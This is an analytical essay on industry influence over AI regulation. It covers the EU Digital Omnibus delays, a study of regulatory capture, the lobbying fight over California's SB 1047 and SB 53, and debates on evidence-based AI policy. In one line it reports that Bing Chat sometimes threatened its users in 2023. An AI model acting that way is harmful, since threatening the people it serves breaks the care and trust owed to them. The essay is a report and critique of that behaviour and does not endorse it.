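In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act and other digital laws, and described its aim as simplification. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with lobbying papers and finds close matches. The trade association DigitalEurope, for example, had asked the Commission to stop treating coded personal records as personal data when the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone from them, and the Commission proposed almost exactly that.

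That example concerns data protection law, not the AI Act. The two groups also say that insurers, rather than technology companies, made the decisive push on another clause. They say the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023.

The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the AI part of the package in May 2026 and adopted it in June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

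| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duty on each member state to run a supervised testing scheme | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers gave industry only some of the relief on offer. They postponed the duty to watermark AI-generated content until 2 December 2026, a delay two months shorter than the Commission had proposed, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties for general-purpose models did not change, according to the law firm Steptoe. The delay therefore mainly affects protections against present harms and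 leaves the rules that touch on catastrophic risk unchanged.

Lawmakers also changed the substance of some rules. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to "take measures to support" that understanding. The stricter duty had applied since February 2025, so the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is not quite right to state that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk.

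### Birhane and colleagues' count

The most systematic attempt to describe the industry's methods is by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. From their notes, and from earlier writing on tobacco, oil and drug companies, the team drew up a list of ways in which an industry can capture its regulators. They revised the list as they tried it out on articles and ended with 27 mechanisms in five categories:

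| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies they regulated, or the reverse |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards, enlisting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Playing down harms, sponsoring research, governments adopting industry's framing |

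They then labelled 100 news articles. They tested the scheme on the first 25, which were drawn at random from articles the experts had collected. The other 75 came from a search covering three periods: the British AI summit and the final talks on the AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the summit in South Korea in 2024, and the one in Paris in 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, because an earlier analysis had rated Reuters the most reliable source, and sampled 75 of the 181 that met their criteria.

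Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture, 79 in the test set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Epistemic and discourse influence was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law, which included breaches of privacy, copyright and competition law.

The researchers also found arguments that served to justify the industry's conduct in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common, "regulation stifles innovation", appeared in 16, followed by "red tape", which presents rules as excessive or obsolete, in 15. National interest came third, with warnings about falling behind other countries in an "AI race", and competitiveness was fourth, with 12. The researchers observe that talk of red tape tends to come before open calls for deregulation. They cite Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who moved from "simplification" to deregulation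 in October 2025.

The study is descriptive, and Birhane and colleagues say it cannot show whether any mechanism changed a law. Its articles cover the United States and Britain as well as the EU, and its results depend heavily on what journalists report. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the test set but in only 3% of those from Reuters. This is probably because the experts had collected stories about lobbying, while a news agency covering summits had little reason to write them, and not because lobbying had become rarer.

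Labelling the articles took a good deal of judgment. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a recognised method, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

A more serious problem is that the scheme has no test for whether an argument is sound. A government that repeats industry's position and slights other views counts as an instance of capture, and "regulation stifles innovation" counts as a justification for capture whether or not the rule in question stifled innovation. The 249 instances therefore can't be read as a count of misleading claims.

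### Whether the rules were premature

The claim that "regulation stifles innovation" is too vague to be true or false, but more specific versions can be checked, and some hold up. The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would oversee compliance. The European Union said this made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements start.

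Late standards are a good reason to postpone a rule until the standards exist, but not to weaken it. The amending law postponed rules and also weakened them. Lawmakers gave a separate reason for narrowing the definition of a safety component, saying the old wording was so unclear that it risked covering systems that posed no danger to health or safety.

Large technology companies also help to write the standards. A participant in that work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that companies with big budgets led the process, and that it was "so captured" that the standards would never match the spirit of the Act. The participant did not accuse anyone of slowing the drafting. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new deadlines as fixed dates, which limits what anyone could gain by delaying the standards further.

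Some critics of the Act had no AI products to sell. Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, objected in 2023 that classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on an academic law blog, that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that Brussels has only gained more time.

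## California's SB 1047, 2024

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 made most of their case in public, through open letters, podcasts and a website. The legislature published every version of the bill, so anyone can check a claim against the version that was current when the claim was made. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, both houses approved an amended version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

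### What the bill required

SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered AI models that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

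The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and from punishing employees who reported such a risk.

If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the first fine could be at most about $10 million.

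The California Legislature's April draft was broader because it set no minimum cost and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one that had used 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training became cheaper, that clause would have covered smaller and smaller developers. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists several later versions, and the 3 July version was current during much of the public argument.

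| | April draft | 3 July version | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; also very large modifications of such models, at any cost | The same, but modifications had to cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous abilities, or follow a plan that gave "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
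| Lying to the state about compliance | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability |
| Shutdown | Copies on computers that "a person" controlled | Covered models, and modified versions that the developer controlled | Only models that the developer controlled |

### The campaign against it

Two start-up investors led the public opposition: Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that later spent heavily on elections, and Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that both owned stakes in OpenAI.

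A16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, which claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), a podcast interview that the firm published as a Q&A, Midha asked listeners to phone their assembly members and post on Twitter (now X), where he said many legislators paid attention. Y Combinator organised a letter that roughly 140 start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The trade group Chamber of Progress started an online petition the same week, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Y Combinator's letter and Midha's interview both carried their sponsors' names, so neither was a case of hidden sponsorship.

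Midha, a partner at a16z, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" that would favour large companies with large legal teams. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which suggests they did not expect to gain from it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and eventually supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed it.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

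The bill required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. Y Combinator concluded in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Geek News Central, *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*, 2024).

That is false, and it was also false of the April draft. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) explains that a person commits perjury in California by wilfully stating something they know to be untrue. Prosecutors rarely charge it. The April draft also protected developers who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied.

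Wiener had rebutted the claim a month before Y Combinator's letter, writing in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024) that "No one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes." On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he called the claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic".

Other opponents described the provision accurately. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned of potential "imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities". The introduction to Midha's interview contains much the same warning, although Midha then said that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. Nobody has shown that Y Combinator's staff had read Wiener's May letter, but they should have checked what perjury means before writing to legislators about a perjury clause.

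Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, made a better argument in a letter of 2 August (a16z, 2024). He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But he worried that executives would have to swear to estimates of how much harm a model might do and how likely its safeguards were to fail, and that a prosecutor might treat the omission of a remote danger as a lie. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng raised a similar problem in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, asking how developers could swear that they had met requirements they could not interpret.

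Some officials also expected convictions. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes a state Senate committee's estimate that the wider perjury law would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars for extra incarceration. The argument about criminal penalties was therefore real, but it applied to people who might be accused of lying. The legislature dropped the perjury clause in August.

### Proof that a model is safe

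Midha said the bill required developers "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee". Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were right that the task would have been "virtually impossible".

In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign, Lovely replies that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which the text at the time of Midha's interview said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Ramaswamy quoted the same clause in August, but by then his complaint was that the bill never explained what "reasonable assurance" did mean. That complaint is fair, but it is inconsistent with Midha's claim that developers had to prove a negative.

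The claim had a stronger basis in April, when the bill exempted developers from most of its duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. Developers could try to do this before training began. The test was very demanding for a new kind of model, so Lovely is not quite right that the bill "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. But the exemption was optional, and developers who could not meet the test could proceed under a safety plan.

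In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied in negligence cases for centuries. Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably contributed to this change, and that the new wording would have led to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

### Start-ups

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers". Y Combinator and a16z made similar claims, which Brookings calls potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill.

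The concern that the draft would burden small developers and academics was reasonable at first. In his May letter, Wiener accepted that some people held it in good faith, and by mid-June he had added the $100 million minimum.

A16z kept making the claim. Ramaswamy argued in August that the bill still applied to fine-tuning (training an existing model further) "regardless of training costs". The July version set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, but it did require at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Ramaswamy's footnote lists only three existing models that had reached that figure in their entire training: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. A small company was not going to fine-tune on that scale. Brookings says that a16z had misread the bill's definition of a developer.

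Ramaswamy also wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. His evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, including a16z in several cases. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and few people hearing "start-up" would picture a company that can spend $100 million on one model.

The bill could still have affected small companies indirectly, because many of them build on models that larger developers give away. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports Meta's argument that developers would stop releasing such models if they feared liability for what others did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within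 a year. Although the bill failed, the best open models were Chinese by late 2026.

### The end of open-source AI

Developers of open-source AI publish their models for anyone to download and change. Midha said the bill would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that its "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", since a developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

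Wiener answered that the shutdown rule had never applied to models outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amended definition was still ambiguous, because it limited modified versions to those the developer controlled but also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Ramaswamy pointed this out, and Brookings, which is otherwise critical of the bill's opponents, calls Li's claim ambiguous for the same reason. The legislature added the missing limit in August.

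The opponents had found a real flaw in the rule's wording, and Wiener was wrong to deny it. But he had publicly explained since May what he meant the rule to do, and had asked for suggestions on the wording, so the flaw was a poor reason to predict that the bill would ruin open-source AI.

Even the corrected bill would have made some open releases legally riskier for developers. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have decided that a developer who published a dangerous model with such easily removed safeguards had not taken reasonable care.

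Lovely points out that Li did not tell Fortune's readers a16z had invested in her company. Several Democrats in Congress cited her article in a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and the letter, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in a letter of its own. These four opinions were not independent, because they shared some of the same reasoning.

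The members of Congress also told Newsom that companies would have to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet issued. Supporters of the bill replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July. The April draft did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's, but the final text only required them to consider it. The members may have been working from an old version.

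### Fair objections

Ng told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that SB 1047 was not one. He and other critics thought its duties were too vague. He wrote that leading researchers did not agree on how to protect models against misuse or on what protection would be "appropriate". Wiener answered that existing law already required every developer to take reasonable care, and that the bill spelled out what this involved. He had a point, but the bill also added audits and large fines when it was still unsettled what the duty required.

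Wiener also understated how much the bill would change developers' liability. In July he told a16z and Y Combinator that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. According to Brookings, the bill then allowed the attorney general to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. The legislature removed that power in August, at Anthropic's request.

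Developers had reason to object to liability for what others did to their models. Brookings found that under the 16 May version of the bill, one company could alter another's model indefinitely and the original developer would remain liable. The final text shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model. Below that sum, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supported the goal of accountability but warned that the rules could also cover models built by public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers.

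Many critics wanted the law to govern how people use AI instead of how companies build it. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, would have regulated autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a relative's voice first. Wiener replied that other bills before the legislature dealt with deepfakes and discrimination.

Which approach is better depends on the risk. A rule about use works for a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, because the bank can be found and fined. It does little to stop someone who wants to build a biological weapon and doesn't intend to obey California law. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is remote can therefore understand SB 1047 correctly and still have a consistent reason to reject it.

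### Two polls, opposite results

In July 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which sided with the bill's supporters, found that 59% of Californians polled supported it and 20% opposed it (AIPI, 2024). In an August survey, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against (*August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047*, 2024).

AIPI described the bill to respondents as requiring safety tests, then gave them arguments from both sides. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also read that opponents accused those supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the law to create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. Most respondents who took a side backed the bill even after reading the disputed claim about small developers.

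The Chamber told its respondents that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that such rules might drive investment and jobs out of California, then asked for their opinion "Given everything you just read". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's penalty language. The bill allowed fines of that size, but only for companies that trained models costing more than $100 million, so respondents were judging a description that did not match the bill.

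AIPI then wrote a new questionnaire with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters were in favour, and Astral Codex Ten gives the result as 62% to 25%. This is the best of the three measurements because an opponent helped to word the questions. Support differed by about 30 points across the polls. Wording is by far the most likely reason, though the polls also used different samples, which may explain part of the gap. Few people follow state bills closely, so most respondents were probably reacting to the description they had just read.

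### The veto and SB 53

Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he also objected that the bill covered models based on their size rather than the risk of the setting where people used them. He did not repeat the claims about jail, proof of safety or the end of open-source AI.

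Newsom's reasoning is close to the fair objection about regulating uses, and nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill covered too many developers. He did share the opponents' general worry about innovation. At a symposium in May, before Y Combinator published its letter, he warned California not to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object". Astral Codex Ten doubts that he meant his stated reasons and suspects that wealthy donors influenced him, but its account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. The effect of the false claims is clearer in the bill's wording, which Brookings says the legislature changed partly to accommodate misconceptions.

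On the day of the veto, Newsom named a group of AI advisers, with Li first on the list. Their work led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which draws lessons from the tobacco and oil industries.

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law has no shutdown rule, no compulsory outside audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it targets the same class of very large models that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for singling out. Wiener's office considers it the nation's first AI safety law.

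## Demands for more evidence before regulating

In his veto message, Newsom also wrote that the approach to AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress urging the veto had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and argues that if lawmakers demand too much evidence before regulating, the evidence becomes harder to get.

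### The argument for waiting

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a careful version of the argument. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. The group included Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, who had criticised SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

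1. Scientists do not yet understand the gravest risks well enough to say which rules would reduce them.
2. Rules written without that understanding can do more harm than good, and they are hard to undo.
3. Attention to speculative harms takes time and money away from harms that people already suffer.
4. If a danger is real, evidence of it will arrive early enough for lawmakers to act.

Few people state the last premise, but the conclusion depends on it.

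The argument that too little is known to justify regulation is strong for catastrophic risk but weak for present harms. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody has past data to calibrate a probability of disaster from AGI. In the California report, however, Bommasani and colleagues list scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent as risks with established evidence. The argument therefore does not support policy adviser Jacob Helberg's dismissal of action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

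Supporters of waiting also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A model that repeats a recipe anyone can find online adds little risk. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) for keeping the existing regulatory regime until governments understand the marginal risks. He told an audience that, as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias", according to Fortune (2024).

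Thresholds for computing power show how an early rule can lock in a mistake. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order both singled out models by the computing power used to train them, and the 17 researchers saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has since fallen, so models that lawmakers meant to cover can soon fall below a fixed threshold.

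Inaction can also lock in mistakes, because early choices are hard to reverse whether a legislature makes them or leaves them to developers. The internet's designers, for example, built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the weaknesses remained as businesses built on the same foundations.

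### Whether speculative harms crowd out real ones

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

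Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher throughout. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

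This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of one risk displaces fear of another. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it does not cover legislators' time or research budgets. Critics would have to show that talk of catastrophe caused the neglect there. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for one supposed effect of that talk, the rush of investment into AI: ChatGPT attracted the money, and worry about catastrophe followed.

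### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly dispute the premise that evidence will arrive in time. Developers decide which dangers to study and which results to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which other developers could have learned from.

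Companies can also have legal reasons not to find out whether their products are dangerous. Lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in court. If a government acts only on documented dangers, a company that documents none can avoid regulation as well as lawsuits.

In a more detailed example, from social media, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality products, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

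Bak-Coleman and colleagues also show how statistical standards can affect what counts as evidence. In one study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 (a lower value makes chance a less likely explanation). A later collaboration with Meta found that people who left the platform before the 2020 election were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction for multiple tests and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the well-being study's standard. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the fault lies in the well-being study's looser standard. The difference between the studies doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

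*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, makes the same case about AI. AI companies do much of the safety research and have become more secretive since 2020. Hiscott adds that at a handful of prestigious universities, 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. That figure counts a single old grant the same as a career in industry, so it measures contact with industry rather than bias.

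In a 2025 paper, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research, outside scientists lack the data to replace it, and the companies then cite the missing evidence when they resist rules. Orben and Matias propose requiring less evidence to start testing a remedy whenever a company obstructs independent research, which would remove the company's incentive to leave harms unstudied.

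In the nine months after the veto, however, developers themselves published much of the evidence on catastrophic risk that the California report cites. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence arrived before a disaster, as the argument for waiting requires, but only because the companies chose to test their models and publish the results.

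### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but see it as a reason not to delay process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

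They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI. They think a badly drafted registration rule would do negligible harm, since at worst it would create some unnecessary paperwork.

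That argument is persuasive for registration but less so for compulsory testing. Hiscott notes that standardised laboratory tests miss much of what happens when people use a model in the real world. If nobody knows which tests reveal a danger, a legal duty to test could produce reassuring documents about an unsafe model. In that case, the gaps in the science are a reason to design the duty carefully and revise it often.

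The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, reports of harmful incidents and an early-warning system, and thought a registry of capable models might help. They mainly wanted more study of which models to cover and what developers should disclose, whereas Casper and colleagues would legislate at once. SB 53 consists largely of process rules. SB 1047 combined such rules with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so a person could consistently oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53.

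### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues print three pleas for caution with the subjects blacked out and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. The pleas are hard to tell apart, though one comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the climate contrarian Fred Singer in 1990, and one from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

Calls for more evidence before regulating AI resemble the tobacco industry's calls for research only in their wording. The tobacco industry's calls misled people because strong studies already existed and the companies had reason to know it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Hiscott concedes another difference, that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the risks of their own products.

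The comparison with tobacco holds better for incentives, since AI companies also gain from delay and control much of the relevant information. It may understate the danger of waiting. Smoking killed people gradually, so late rules could still save lives, but no rule can help after an irreversible catastrophe. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its next launch, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

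Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but Casper and colleagues go too far in calling them "conveniently hidden", since that December Fortune described Li as the founder of World Labs.

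Transformer proposes testing the sincerity of people who ask for more evidence by asking them to say in advance which finding would change their minds. This is a better test than searching for their motives. For example, a government could require strict security for any model that can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, and impose nothing before then. The 17 researchers did propose a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses. Casper and colleagues object that its milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. The first, a taxonomy of risks, arguably existed already.

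### Do companies flood regulators with technical material?

A different worry is that companies supply too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced groups gain when they flood officials with more technical material than others can match.

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the comments in 40 federal dockets on AI, which are the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. They chose only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

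The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed unreadable files, attached reports and articles, and mass comments, which left 2,664.

In a mass-comment campaign, many people send the same letter or nearly the same one. The researchers flagged and excluded comments in the same docket that were more than 90% alike, because copies add no new evidence and earlier research found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. In their example, two letters open with "an everyday American" and oppose copyright exemptions for OpenAI and Google. One writer works in animation and the other owns a small business. People can sincerely sign a form letter, so a mass campaign is not necessarily astroturfing.

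Tran and colleagues then used a language model to find each sentence that cited a source, and checked its work against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, with websites making up more than half. Finally, they compared types of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant. The table gives each group's rate of citation as a multiple of the rate for businesses:

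| Commenter | All sources | Research | Legal | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* | 1.6* |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* | 3.4 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from businesses.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Tran and colleagues conclude in their summary that universities, government bodies and civil society groups all supplied significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Their detailed results support this for research, but only civil society groups clearly exceeded businesses in legal sources.

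Tran and colleagues reason that if companies were capturing regulators through comments, businesses would have supplied more technical information and cited more formal literature than other commenters. Businesses did neither, so the researchers find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and of these, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

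Trade associations complicate this result because they often represent the same companies but cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies argue informally and their associations provide the legal citations.

The study is also a better test of citation habits than of flooding. Flooding depends on volume, and the researchers removed much of the effect of volume by comparing comments of equal length. They left out attached reports, and they would have counted a company's own technical data only if the comment cited a source for it. The study also did not include the mass comments, so it cannot show whether anyone tried to overwhelm an agency with the number of comments.

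Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what most of the cited websites contained, how commenters used their sources or whether any citation influenced a regulator. They also note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, none of which appears in a docket. Dockets also omit private meetings, but senior officials in Brussels publish lists of theirs, and most of the listed meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

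Tran and colleagues think the industry's sparse citations conflict with its calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. They did not check whether the companies making those calls are the ones that cite little, so their figures cannot show that any particular company is inconsistent.

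## The effort to block US state laws on AI

The fight over SB 1047 concerned one bill in one state. In 2025, technology companies, investors and the Trump administration sought a federal measure that would stop states across the country from regulating AI. Congress had not passed a general AI law to replace the state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2024, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had opposed SB 1047, proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules, according to *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). Thierer works at R Street. A year later, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year version into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. To fit the rules for budget bills, the Senate version tied the pause to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States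 would have had to choose between the money and their power to regulate AI.

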